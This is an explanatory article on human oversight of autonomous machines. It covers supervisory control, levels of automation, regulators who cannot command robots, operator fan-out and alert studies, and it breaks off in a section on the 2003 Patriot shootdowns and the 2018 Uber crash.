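# Human oversight of autonomous systems that operators cannot directly command

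## Two ways to oversee a machine: overriding it or setting its rules

Human oversight of automated systems means watching machines that act without continuous human control, and correcting or limiting what they do. Engineers and psychologists have studied it for decades, mostly in aircraft, power stations, chemical plants and remotely operated vehicles, where the person on watch can take over. Other people oversee machines they cannot command. A road authority sets tolls for cars it does not own, and a stock exchange sets limits for trading programs it did not write. Both can change the conditions under which the machines act, but the machines still make the decisions.

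A single driverless taxi can be subject to both kinds of oversight. In early November 2026, California Highway Patrol officers were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 near San Francisco to clear debris. A driverless Waymo taxi approached the stopped cars and edged towards an opening near the patrol cars. Officers steered their cruisers into the gap, and the taxi moved back into line, as Potter reports in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*. The Highway Patrol had no contact with Waymo before or after the incident.

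Waymo can rewrite the same taxi's software and restrict its trips. Later that month it did both, according to Hogan in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*. It suspended freeway driving nationwide and recalled its taxis for a software update to deal with closed freeway lanes and intersections where a person directs traffic. Staff can also send a car advice remotely, though the car keeps control of the driving. The officers on the freeway could do none of this. For them the taxi was fully autonomous, since it made all its own decisions and they could only change the road in front of it.

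### Supervisory control and the ten levels of automation

Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, did much to define supervisory control, the arrangement in which the overseer can step in. In *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, Sheridan and Hennessy (1984) compare it to running an office. A supervisor gives the staff general directives, and they turn these into detailed actions and report back in summary form. In supervisory control, a computer takes the place of the staff.

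Under their strict definition, one or more people set the starting conditions for a computer, adjust it from time to time and receive information from it, while the computer itself closes a control loop. This means that the computer measures the effects of its actions through sensors and corrects them without waiting for the person, as an autopilot does when it holds an altitude. A broader definition also includes computers that only condense data for a display, or expand a short command into detailed actions, without such feedback. The operator may not know which kind is at work, because everything passes through the computer either way.

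Under both definitions the person can intervene. In supervisory control, then, someone monitors an automated system and can override its decisions, change its goals or take over. To override a machine's decision is to replace or cancel it. Sheridan and Hennessy give the example of a lift operator who sees a passenger coming and presses the "door open" button while the doors are closing. In larger systems the supervisor repeats five steps: planning, instructing the computer, monitoring it and making small adjustments, intervening when necessary, and learning from the result to plan better. The person's share of this work varies. In a nuclear power station, electronics trigger the main safeguards in an extreme emergency, and the operators handle the follow-up and the less threatening failures.

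In 1978 Sheridan and William Verplank drew up a scale of ten levels for dividing decisions between a person and a computer. In the wording now in common use it runs roughly as follows:

1. The computer gives no help, and the person decides and acts.
2. The computer lists all the options.
3. The computer narrows the options to a few.
4. The computer suggests one option.
5. The computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
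6. The computer allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. The computer acts, and always informs the person afterwards.
8. The computer acts, and informs the person only on request.
9. The computer acts, and itself determines whether to inform the person.
10. The computer decides everything and acts without regard to the person.

Level 6 is the highest level at which a person can veto an action before it happens. At higher levels, a person may still be able to switch the machine off or change its instructions for next time, but the decision has already taken effect. Even at level 6, the operator may be unable to use the veto in practice. In *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, Firlej and Taeihagh (2020) describe a hypothetical weapon that engages targets on its own while an operator has a very restricted time to stop it. In their view, whether a person controls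 such a weapon depends on whether the operator can actually use the veto in combat.

A single number also cannot show which functions a machine performs by itself. Some precision-guided munitions move and trigger themselves but do not choose their targets, while the Samsung SGR-1 sentry gun finds targets with motion detectors but does not fire by itself. In 2000, Sheridan, Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens proposed rating four functions separately: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out.

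The level also depends on the overseer. In *Regulating Highly Automated Robot Ecologies*, Shen, Al Khemeiri and colleagues place robots that belong to other people at level 10 "from the regulator's perspective", although each robot's owner decides its goals and algorithms. Level 10 in this sense means that this overseer has no way to alter a robot's decisions, though someone else may well have one.

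### The regulator and its instruments

A regulator here is any person or body that influences autonomous agents through their surroundings but cannot override their decisions. Government agencies are the usual example, but a stock exchange, a power company or a patrol officer can also be a regulator. Shen and colleagues call the regulated agents a highly automated robot ecology (HARE), meaning a collection of autonomous robots or software agents that have different owners and share resources or an activity. Examples would be driverless cars on a city's roads or automated buildings that draw on the same water supply.

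Regulators have several instruments:

- Information. A road authority can announce a lane closure, and a power company can tell buildings when demand will peak.
- Prices. Tolls make a crowded road less attractive, and electricity prices that change through the day move consumption to other hours.
- Physical layout. Road structure and barriers determine which routes exist at all. The cruisers on Interstate 280 were an improvised barrier.
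- Design standards. Tennessee and California, as Firlej and Taeihagh report, required automated vehicles to carry equipment that notifies others of a crash and records the vehicle's speed, direction and location before it.
- Permits. On 11 November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles added a freeway restriction to Waymo's permit, according to Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.
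- Halts. An exchange can suspend trading in a share, which stops every program that trades it there.
- Penalties. Fines and tickets make a forbidden act expensive.

Some of these reach the machine directly. A routing program can take a toll into account within seconds, and a barrier works on any car that can detect it. Permits and penalties work through the owner. *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF* (Maxwell, 2026) describes another Waymo driving around San Francisco with a parking ticket stuck to its windshield. Such a ticket can affect later behaviour only if somebody at the company reads it and changes something.

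Going through a machine's owner is slower than overriding the machine, but it can affect a whole fleet. Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that the department ordered Waymo off the state's freeways after what it called "recurring incursions" into active construction zones, including one in which three Waymos entered a closure on Highway 101. Waymo also suspended freeway rides in its other markets, which the order didn't cover.

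A halt comes closest to an override. It stops agents from acting, usually many at once, but the regulator does not replace their decisions with its own. A regulator's jurisdiction and budget determine which instruments it can use and how far. For example, local law determines whether a transport authority may charge tolls and how it may change them, and the authority's budget determines what toll system it can build and maintain.

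### The price of anarchy and the limits of mechanism design

The economic case for a regulator is that agents each serving their own owner can produce a result that is bad for everyone. Game theorists call the size of this loss the price of anarchy. They usually state it as the ratio between the worst outcome in which no agent gains by changing its own choice and the best outcome that coordination could achieve.

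Suppose 60 driverless cars, each with a different owner, have to get from A to B. The long road always takes 60 minutes. The short road takes one minute for every car on it, so 10 cars would need 10 minutes each. The short road can never take more than 60 minutes, so no car loses by choosing it, and all 60 may end up there. Each then needs 60 minutes, for a total of 3,600 minutes. If 30 cars took the long road instead, they would still need 60 minutes each, but the other 30 would need only 30 minutes each. The total would be 1,800 + 900 = 2,700 minutes, the lowest possible. The price of anarchy is 3,600 divided by 2,700, or 4/3, which means that without coordination the cars spend a third more time than necessary.

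A toll can close the gap if every owner counts it as equal to 30 minutes of travel. With 30 cars on it, the short road is then no better than the long one, and the owner of a thirty-first car would lose by joining. But to set the toll, the regulator has to know how much the owners value their time. Suppose it charges $5 because it assumes they value 30 minutes at $5, when they actually value it at $20. The toll then counts for only seven and a half minutes, so 52 cars stay on the short road. Total travel time is 3,184 minutes, and the toll recovers less than half of the avoidable loss.

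Economists who work on mechanism design try to solve this problem in advance. They start with a desired outcome and work backwards to rules that will produce it when agents pursue their own goals. They often aim for a strategy-proof mechanism, in which no agent gains by misstating what it wants. The standard example is a sealed-bid auction in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Bidders' own bids determine whether they win but not the price they pay, so they gain nothing by bidding more or less than the item is worth to them.

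Strategy-proof mechanisms are often impractical for machines with many owners, and Shen and colleagues give several reasons. Such mechanisms do not always exist, especially where agents arrive and act continuously. Where they exist in theory, they may require too much computation, or owners may not want to disclose the information. The designer also needs to know in advance what states the robots can be in and what actions they can take, and an auction may be too slow a way to find out. Shen and colleagues conclude that the regulator has to experiment in real time, and they had people do this by setting tolls and prices for simulated robots. This is harder with adaptive agents, which change their behaviour as they learn from experience, because a toll that worked last month may not have the same effect today.

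### Three reasons why a person cannot command a machine

So far the obstacle to command has been ownership, which is a legal and organisational obstacle. Often a technical means of control exists, but someone else holds it. Shen and colleagues write that a regulator cannot interrupt the robots' algorithms without the owners' permission, which implies that it could with permission. A contract or a statute could, for example, give police a way to stop a driverless car.

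Changing the law cannot make a person react faster, so an operator who owns a machine and has every right to command it may still act too late. Distance adds delay and deprives the operator of what someone on the spot would see and hear. The available remedies mostly have to be put in place beforehand: limits that the machine cannot exceed, automatic shutdown, or slower operation.

The designers may also have left out the controls. Firlej and Taeihagh noted in 2020 that carmakers in Arizona could already build and operate cars without a steering wheel, brake pedal or accelerator. A passenger may own such a car and have plenty of time to react, but have no controls to use. The remedy is to redesign the machines, which can be expensive once they are on the road.

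One machine can present several of these obstacles at once, but they need different remedies, and it is easy to apply the wrong one. For example, a legal right to intervene does not help an overseer who cannot react in the milliseconds the machine takes to act.

### Workload and situation awareness

Research on supervisors has concentrated on how the job affects them. Workload is the share of a person's attention and mental capacity that a task takes up. The most common measure is the NASA Task Load Index, which Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland published in 1988. After the task, people rate it from 0 to 100 on six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance (where a high rating means poor performance), effort and frustration. From each of the 15 possible pairs of scales, they then choose the one that contributed more to the workload. A scale's weight is the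 number of times it is chosen, and the index is the sum of the weighted ratings divided by 15.

An operator might rate mental demand at 80, time pressure at 70, effort at 60, frustration at 40, performance at 30 and physical demand at 10, with weights of 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0. The weighted sum is 970, and dividing it by the total weight of 15 gives an index of about 65. The index averages judgements the operator makes after the fact, so it may miss a short peak that mattered a great deal.

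Situation awareness is the overseer's understanding of what is going on. Mica Endsley, a human-factors engineer, divides it into three levels: perceiving the relevant elements, understanding what they mean, and foreseeing what will happen next. An officer on Interstate 280 had to notice that the taxi was moving, understand that it was not treating the patrol cars as a barrier, and anticipate the gap it was heading for. An operator can reach the first level but fail at the second, for example by reading a number correctly but missing that it indicates a fault.

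Sheridan and Hennessy point out that a supervisor cannot be aware of every event in a supervisory system, because such systems are complex and partly act on their own. Even with full access, they add, the supervisor might be unable to weigh all the relevant factors. Their ideal system would give the person all the information appropriate to a particular decision and no more, in the most understandable form. It would also alert the person to conditions that need attention and give some indication of what each possible action would lead to.

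### The out-of-the-loop problem

People who only monitor automation lose awareness and skill, which makes them slow or wrong when they have to step in. This is the out-of-the-loop problem, and *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of its causes. The paper begins with designers who regard the operator as unreliable and automate whatever they can. The operator is left with the tasks that nobody knew how to automate, including watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

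Taking over requires skills that fade without use. An expert operator who has spent months monitoring may handle the controls like a beginner and make the process swing around its target. Knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often. A sound decision also requires understanding the current state of the process, which takes time. Bainbridge mentions manual operators who came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. An operator who has to act at once can't do this. Something is also probably wrong when an operator has to take over, so the operator needs more skill than usual and a lighter workload.

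Monitoring is no easier. Even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source of information where very little happens. Making them keep a written log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A deeper problem is that the person cannot check in real time that the computer is following its rules correctly, because the computer is there to decide faster than a person and on more dimensions. The operator can judge only whether the results look acceptable, and Bainbridge concludes that the human monitor has been given "an impossible task".

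The remedies she considers are partial. Alarms can monitor the system, but someone must then notice when the alarms fail. Operators can take manual control for a short period in each shift or practise on simulators, but simulators cannot reproduce faults that nobody has thought of. Where shutting down is simple and cheap, the system should do it automatically. A failure that unfolds within seconds requires a reliable automatic response, and if that is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the plant. The most successful systems, which rarely need human intervention, may require the greatest investment in training.

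Much of this argument assumes a person who once controlled the machine or might have to take control of it. A road authority that sets tolls has no manual skill to lose, but it still has to notice problems and predict the effects of its next action, often without knowing how the agents work. Shen and colleagues expect regulators to have problems with awareness and workload similar to those supervisors have.

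### Authority and accountability

Authority is the recognised power to decide or change what a system does. Accountability is having to answer for an outcome and bear the consequences. Ideally the same person has both, but automation can easily separate them. An operator may have to answer for a machine that acted too fast to stop, and an officer may have clear legal authority over traffic but no way to give a driverless car orders.

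The idea of meaningful human control, which grew out of debates about autonomous weapons, is an influential attempt to keep authority and accountability together. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, describe it as a combination of understanding how the system decides, intervening effectively, and tracing responsibility to a person. On their account, there is a clear basis for settling who is responsible when people can show that they met their reasonable duties of control at the critical stages, but responsibility blurs and accountability fails if people give up control entirely. The argument fits supervisors well. It is harder to apply to regulators, who by definition cannot intervene in the machine's decisions but may still have to answer to the public for the permit they granted or the toll they set.

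A supervisor's authority can also be incomplete. The United States Department of Defense's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons provided for a human operator to step in when a weapon could not complete an engagement as intended, but Firlej and Taeihagh found no specific guidelines on how to do so. Such an operator can intervene but has little guidance on when to do it, which makes it difficult for them to answer for the result.

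### Direct control, indirect control and the language of loops

Firlej and Taeihagh divide human control into direct and indirect control. Direct control takes two forms. A human in the loop is continuously engaged with the system, like someone driving a car. A human on the loop lets the system act but can override it, usually as a last resort. Indirect control, or control by design, is work done beforehand to make the system trustworthy, such as testing, verification and legal review. It also includes built-in ethical guidance for situations like an unavoidable crash, though they found this guidance still undeveloped.

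The two American policies they studied balanced control by design and override differently. The 2012 weapons directive combined the two, requiring designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and providing the power to stop an engagement. But officials could waive the testing and the override provision in cases of "urgent military operational need", leaving only the legal review binding. Federal guidance on automated vehicles no longer assumed a human driver and relied mainly on voluntary safety standards.

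Indirect control and the regulator's instruments overlap in design standards and permits. Tolls, announcements and road layout are mostly not indirect control, because they influence a machine after it has left the factory and do not make its design more trustworthy. The scheme also classifies systems, even though an owner can have direct control of a system that a police officer cannot control.

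Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) argue in *Humanwashing* that "human in the loop" now serves mainly to suggest safety, much as "greenwashing" suggests care for the environment. They attribute this partly to confusion between two kinds of loop. In an information loop, a person is kept informed, like someone copied into an email, but isn't normally expected to act. In a control loop, sensors send signals to a controller, which sends instructions back to the machinery. A firm can truthfully say that a person is in the loop when that person only receives reports.

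There is an incentive to be vague about a person's role in a decision, since certain protections in European data protection law apply only to decisions based "solely on automated processing". Adding a person also does not reliably improve the outcome. Wilson and colleagues cite a survey of more than a hundred studies, which found that people and AI together did significantly worse, on average, than the better of the two alone, with losses in decision tasks and gains in creative ones. This is a reason to ask for evidence in each case, but it does not show that overrides are useless, because we can infer little about rare emergencies from an average over decision tasks.

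They also hold that the metaphor never suited systems that produce decisions about people, because those systems have no feedback path to the source of their information. But a driverless taxi's sensors, computer and steering do form a control loop, so the phrase can have an exact meaning there if whoever uses it names the person and what that person can change. The patrol officers on Interstate 280 could see the taxi but still had to use their cars to stop it.

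## One operator supervising several unmanned vehicles

An operator has to notice when a machine needs an override, and this takes attention. Researchers have measured how much, mostly in laboratories where one person directs several simulated drones or ground robots. The vehicles travel by themselves until one gets stuck, strays towards a threat or reaches its target. The operator must then notice, decide what to do and send a new instruction. Much of the early interest was military, because a single drone needed several people and the US armed forces wanted one person to supervise several drones.

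### Neglect time, interaction time and fan-out

Fan-out is the number of robots that one person can operate effectively at once. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich derive it from two durations. Neglect time (NT) is how long a robot keeps performing acceptably while its operator ignores it. Interaction time (IT) is how long the operator then needs to restore acceptable performance, including the time to understand the problem and enter the command.

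A robot's full cycle lasts NT + IT, and the operator is busy with it only during IT. It therefore takes up IT / (NT + IT) of the operator's attention. The number of identical robots that fit into one person's attention is the inverse of this fraction:

fan-out = (NT + IT) / IT = NT / IT + 1

Suppose a robot can work alone for 60 seconds and then needs 20 seconds of attention. Its cycle lasts 80 seconds, it takes up a quarter of the operator's time, and the fan-out is 80 / 20 = 4. After helping the first robot, the operator spends 20 seconds on each of the other three. That takes 60 seconds, and then the first robot needs help again. A car with a human driver has a neglect time close to zero, so its fan-out is about one.

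A longer neglect time does not always help. A robot that moves at half speed takes longer to reach the next obstacle, so the operator can ignore it for longer, but it also takes longer to reach its target. Olsen and Goodrich also imagine a robot that accepts instructions in formal logic. It might run unattended for a long time, but writing the instructions could take so long that the operator gains nothing.

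In *Fan-out* (2004), Olsen and Wood tested the formula by holding races. Eight people at identical workstations sent simulated robots through mazes to find ten targets, and the fastest won cash prizes. Each person had 18 robots, more than anyone could use, and Olsen and Wood measured fan-out as the average number in motion. Simple robots stopped at the first obstacle, bouncing robots could get past small ones, and planning robots could find a path around everything within range of their sensors.

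| Robot type | Fan-out, many obstacles | Fan-out, fewer obstacles | Fan-out, many obstacles and a low-resolution screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1.46 | 1.84 | 1.12 |
| Bouncing | 2.94 | 3.36 | 2.47 |
| Planning | 5.11 | 9.09 | 3.97 |

All the robots had the same controls, so under the formula the interaction time should have been the same for each type. Nobody can directly observe how long an operator spends thinking about a robot, so Olsen and Wood calculated a substitute for interaction time by dividing the average time a robot stayed active after a command by the measured fan-out. In the mazes with many obstacles, the results were 3.06, 2.77 and 2.88, which did not differ statistically significantly. The low-resolution screen, on which people had to scroll to see the whole maze, raised the figure by between 25% and 46%.

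The formula worked less well when Olsen and Wood varied the robots' speed. Slowing the bouncing robots raised fan-out from 1.62 to 4.44, but the calculated interaction effort also rose, from 2.53 to 3.51. They had expected something like this, because an operator with more robots spends longer checking them all and remembering what each one was doing. A fan-out calculated from a few robots is therefore too high for a large fleet.

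Neglect time also depends on the operator. Olsen and Wood first tried to measure it with no operator present, by placing a robot at random and timing it until it got stuck. The resulting values were too high because real operators turned robots around before they reached dead ends, and gave only short, safe instructions to robots they did not trust. The simulated robots also could not crash, so a fan-out of five in these races means only that five robots kept moving. It does not show that one person could keep five real robots safe.

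### Waiting time

Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, argue that such estimates must also include the time a vehicle spends waiting for its operator. A vehicle may wait because the operator is busy with another one, or because the operator has not noticed that it needs help. It also waits while the operator works out a solution, but Cummings and Mitchell count that as interaction time. They add the other delays to the formula as waiting time (WT):

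fan-out = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

With 20 seconds of waiting per interaction, the example becomes 60 / (20 + 20) + 1 = 2.5. The operator can handle two vehicles, and a third only some of the time. Either doubling the neglect time to 120 seconds or eliminating the wait would bring the figure back to four. A designer who cannot make the vehicles more independent may therefore gain as much by helping the operator notice problems sooner.

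In the example, each vehicle takes a quarter of the operator's time, so four vehicles would keep the operator constantly busy even without any waiting. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which performance fell significantly once people were busy more than 70% of the time. Three vehicles already exceed that level, at 75%.

The extended formula is still crude. It treats a vehicle that waits unnoticed as if the operator were working on it, even though the operator may be idle. Waiting time is used to calculate fan-out but also partly depends on it, because queues grow with the number of vehicles. Cummings and Mitchell present the formula as an upper limit, not a prediction. Crandall (2009) calls neglect time and interaction time informative but not rich enough.

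To measure the waiting times, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people supervise four simulated drones each, on a mission to destroy air-defence targets at set times. Nine had piloting experience, but none had operated real drones. In one 30-minute session, seven unexpected events forced them to change the plan, and in another there were 13. Each person used one of four versions of a planning display:

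- Manual: a text table of targets and times.
- Passive: the same information as a coloured timeline.
- Active: the timeline, with busy periods highlighted and suggestions for relieving them.
- Superactive: the timeline, with the computer arming and firing the weapons unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds.

Lost awareness caused most of the waiting, 63% in the easier session and 72% in the harder one. Typically an operator forgot to fire and left a drone circling, or let one fly into a threat area. This delay averaged 264 seconds, against 82 for interaction and 35 for queues. When Cummings and Mitchell put the measured waiting times into the formula for the harder session, estimated capacity fell by 36% with the superactive display and by as much as 67% with the others.

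The active display did unexpectedly badly. In quiet moments its users kept trying to perfect the schedule, even though following one suggestion sometimes created another conflict, and they lost track of the drones. But only three people used each display, so one unusual operator could have changed the result. The software also treated inactivity as a sign of lost awareness, so it might have counted an operator who sat still and thought about a problem as unaware of it.

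*Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles* (Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini, 2010), a review for the US Army, summarises a paper by Cummings and Mitchell on operators supervising four drones at different levels of automation. Operators at the "superactive" level perceived and understood current events best, but they were not the best at predicting future ones. They also wrongly destroyed more targets than operators with less automation.

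### How capacity varies with the task

Estimates of how many vehicles one operator can supervise vary widely. Cummings and Mitchell cite simulations in which one person controlled from one to 12 aircraft, or one to eight ground vehicles. Much of the difference comes from how much of the work each vehicle leaves to the operator. In an experiment by Cummings and Guerlain that Chen and colleagues describe, people redirected missiles in flight while messages interrupted them, and could handle 16 missiles before their performance declined. Cummings and Guerlain compared this with studies of air traffic control, where the limit was 17 aircraft. Under time pressure, their participants often chose a missile that was good enough for a new target instead of the best one.

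The effect of adding vehicles also depends on how the operator gives permission. In 2002 Ruff, Narayanan and Draper gave people one, two or four simulated drones. They compared manual operation with management by consent, in which the computer needs the operator's approval, and management by exception, in which the operator can only veto (roughly level 6 on the ten-level scale). Management by consent led to the most targets destroyed per missile, the best drone survival and the highest awareness of the situation. Awareness declined as the number of drones rose, most steeply in manual operation.

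When the automation was imperfect, at 95% reliability, people using management by consent double-checked its proposals and reported more workload than under management by exception. In a second experiment, in 2004, participants rarely used the automated help, and consent was no longer significantly better. Workload under management by exception rose with time pressure, although the researchers had expected it to relieve people when they were most rushed. Together, the two experiments do not support a general preference for consent.

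Approval can also become a formality. Chen and colleagues report that airline pilots under time pressure in a simulator often failed to detect conflicts before consenting, especially when the automation did more than they expected.

### Automation, awareness and recovery from failure

If the main limit is the wait for an operator who is unaware of events, automating more of the work could lengthen that wait by giving the operator less reason to follow them. Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, tested this with a navigation task and an expert system, a program that applies rules drawn from human experts. When the program failed, lower situation awareness was associated with slower decisions. The amount of control people kept while the program was working strongly affected how much awareness they lost. Endsley and Kiris think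 they most likely lost awareness because they took in information passively when the program did the work, instead of seeking it out and using it.

Later researchers called the wider pattern the lumberjack effect. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, explain it by analogy with felled trees: the higher they are, the harder they fall. More automation improves performance and reduces workload while it works, but makes performance worse when it fails. Their main evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis, led by Onnasch, of 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. The degree was higher if a machine did more of a given function, or if it went beyond gathering and analysing information to choosing and carrying out actions.

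The meta-analysis used rank correlations, which run from −1 to +1. A value of +1 means an outcome always rose with the degree of automation, and 0 means it did not consistently rise or fall.

| Outcome | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after the automation failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Self-rated workload | 12 | −0.24 |
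| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

These figures show how consistent the effects were, but not how large. Many of the original papers did not report effect sizes, so the researchers ranked the conditions in each experiment and counted only statistically significant differences. A delay of two seconds and a delay of two minutes could therefore produce the same correlation. The evidence is strongest for routine performance. The averages for workload and awareness were both close to the threshold for statistical significance, but only awareness reached it. Of the 11 experiments that measured awareness, five found a loss, four found no effect and two found a gain.

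The trade-off looked sharper in six experiments that compared automation that only analysed information with automation that also chose actions. The correlation was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a failure. Only two of the six experiments measured recovery, so the second correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. It still fits Endsley and Kiris's explanation, since people who choose actions themselves have to keep working with the information.

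Most of the 18 experiments used students. Jamieson and Skraaning (2019), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, looked for the same pattern among licensed nuclear operators in a full simulator of a power station. The operators' situation awareness rose with more automation, and the expected effects on workload and on performance after failures did not appear. Jamieson and Skraaning had already argued that simple and complex technologies differ in kind, so results from one may not apply to the other.

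Wickens and colleagues reply that this was not a proper test. The automation in the study guided crews through test procedures, and it kept working when a valve in the plant failed, so it could well have helped crews deal with the valve. The study measured awareness by asking crews how important various readings were, not what their current values were. With eight crews in each condition, it may also have been too small to detect a difference. In their own ratings, crews did report more out-of-the-loop problems with more automation.

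The objection about the valve is the most serious because it distinguishes equipment failures from automation failures, and a drone operator can face both. A working route planner may help an operator respond to an engine failure, and the nuclear study is evidence about this kind of case. If the planner itself gives a bad route, the operator has to recognise the error without its help, which is the situation the lumberjack effect concerns. Wickens and colleagues accept that nobody has settled how far the effect extends to professionals in complex workplaces.

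### Alerts and requests for help

An alert is the most direct way to shorten the wait for an unaware operator, but poor alerts can be worse than none. Chen and colleagues cite Wickens and Dixon's analysis of many experiments, which found that automation that was less than about 70% reliable left people worse off than no automation. False alarms make people slower to respond to alerts, while missed problems make them watch the system more closely and neglect other tasks. In some experiments false alarms had both effects, because people came to distrust the system as a whole. But justified alerts that turned out to need no action increased people's trust, presumably because people could see what had caused the alerts.

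Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, tested whether better-timed alerts would help. Twenty people each supervised a four-legged Boston Dynamics Spot robot as it explored an outdoor area. When the robot was in trouble, they could set waypoints on a map for it to go to. Meanwhile, they had to check the robot's identifications of objects in photographs, so they couldn't watch it constantly. Everyone completed three ten-minute sessions: one without alerts, one with alerts from fixed rules, and one with alerts from a trained program.

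The fixed rules triggered an alert when the robot had barely moved for 12 seconds or had explored nothing new for 10 seconds. Jiang and colleagues trained the other program on records of 134 simulated missions using reinforcement learning, which adjusts a program's behaviour according to rewards. The training rewarded progress and requests that led to useful help, and penalised unnecessary requests. The program also learned to estimate whether the robot could recover alone and whether a person's help was likely to improve matters. It issued alerts mostly when the robot seemed unlikely to recover alone, and more often when help seemed likely to work.

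The robot explored an average of 678 square metres with the learned alerts, compared with 596 with the fixed rules and 569 without alerts. Operators received 10.7 alerts per session with the learned alerts and 17.0 with the fixed rules, and the share that led to an intervention and measurable progress was 63% and 47% respectively. On these averages, roughly four alerts per session did not lead to that result with the learned alerts, compared with nine with the fixed rules. Workload on the NASA Task Load Index was 39 with the learned alerts, 44 with the fixed rules and 52 without alerts.

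Alerts like these could increase fan-out by shortening waiting time and saving some interactions. But Jiang and colleagues tested only one robot per person, and most participants were novices. The robot recovered about three seconds sooner with the learned alerts, but this difference was not statistically significant. Participants also did not trust the robot more or rate its alerts as more useful. With several robots, requests could arrive together and form a queue, which Jiang and colleagues leave to future work.

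### Adjustable automation

Another approach is to let the operator choose how much to delegate. Chen and colleagues describe an experiment by Squire and colleagues using a simulated game between robot teams. Switching between tasks, or between attack and defence, slowed operators' responses by several seconds. But operators finished missions faster when they could choose whether to start a fixed sequence of automated actions or direct robots from point to point. This is evidence that flexible delegation helps in a game, but not that it helps operators recover when automation fails.

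Keeping the automation at a fixed, medium level is a simpler remedy. Manzey and colleagues recommended this where people need to keep their manual skills, after an experiment in which about half the participants accepted a wrong diagnosis from an automated aid. Participants who had used the highest level of automation also did worse when they returned to manual work. The 2014 meta-analysis only partly supports this recommendation. It found no level of automation that had benefits without drawbacks, but advised keeping people involved in choosing and carrying out actions where recovery from failure is a serious concern.

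Users of Cummings and Mitchell's active display kept control of every decision and still lost track of the drones. The advice to keep people involved helps only if the work directs their attention to the vehicles.

### Displays and vibration cues

Transparency displays show what an automated system is doing and what it will do next. NASA teaching slides present transparency as a way to reduce the greater problems that follow when highly automated systems fail. However, the 2014 meta-analysis found no benefit from clearer displays, though it included too few experiments to rule one out. In Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, replacing the text table with a timeline did not significantly shorten interactions, even though the table required far more cross-checking to compare the drones' schedules.

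An operator can miss a change that appears on the screen. In an experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues, summarised by Chen and colleagues, people watched video from an aerial and a ground vehicle and had to report when target icons moved on a map. They noticed few of the changes, and fewest when an icon moved just as the ground vehicle stopped and its status bar flashed. A flashing signal that draws attention to one vehicle can thus make an operator miss a change elsewhere.

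Vibration can give operators information without adding more to the screen. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026) had 18 people monitor a simulated car or drone, one vehicle at a time. Up to three other vehicles converged on it from different directions, and participants reported how many there were, where they came from and in what order. The car had eight possible hazard positions on one plane, while the drone had 14 at three heights. Participants used camera views, a vest that vibrated to show each hazard's direction, or both.

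Participants then rated the demands of the situation, the attention they had available and their understanding. The awareness score is the sum of the attention and understanding ratings minus the demand rating. With cameras alone, it averaged 21.3 for the car and 16.0 for the drone, and workload was also higher for the drone. The vest raised awareness to 23.7 for the car and 21.5 for the drone, with no significant change in workload. With the vest and cameras together, the scores were 25.5 for the car and 21.5 for the drone. Only this combination significantly improved participants' ratings of their understanding compared with cameras alone.

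The comparison suggests that an operator may not be able to manage as many drones as cars, though Wang and colleagues tested only one vehicle at a time. The scores measure how aware participants felt, and earlier research links such ratings more closely to confidence than to accurate knowledge. Participants felt more aware with the vest alone, when their screens were off, than with the camera views alone. The vest signaled every hazard directly, with no false or missing vibrations, so the experiment does not show whether participants would have noticed a hazard it missed.

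## Overrides that failed: the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 and the Uber test-car death of 2018

Most experiments on recovery from failed automation put nobody in danger, but two accidents show the same difficulty in real operations. In 2003, US Army Patriot missile batteries shot down two allied aircraft during the invasion of Iraq, killing three aircrew. In 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The Patriot crews were watching their screens and had the authority to hold their fire, but they trusted a wrong classification. The car's safety driver, who could have braked, was not watching the road.

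### How Patriot classified targets

A Patriot battery has a radar, missile launchers and a control van in which a small crew follows radar tracks on screens. A computer classifies each track, for example as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on a radar's signal. In 2003 the batteries' task was to stop ballistic missiles. They had no assigned role against aircraft but could fire at anti-radiation missiles in self-defence, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense.

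The Patriot's computer compared a track's flight path and other characteristics with stored criteria, including whether the object answered an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal. The battery sends this signal as a coded radio query, and a transponder on a friendly aircraft replies automatically. A correct reply is good evidence that the aircraft is friendly, but silence can mean an enemy, a broken transponder or a battery without the right codes.

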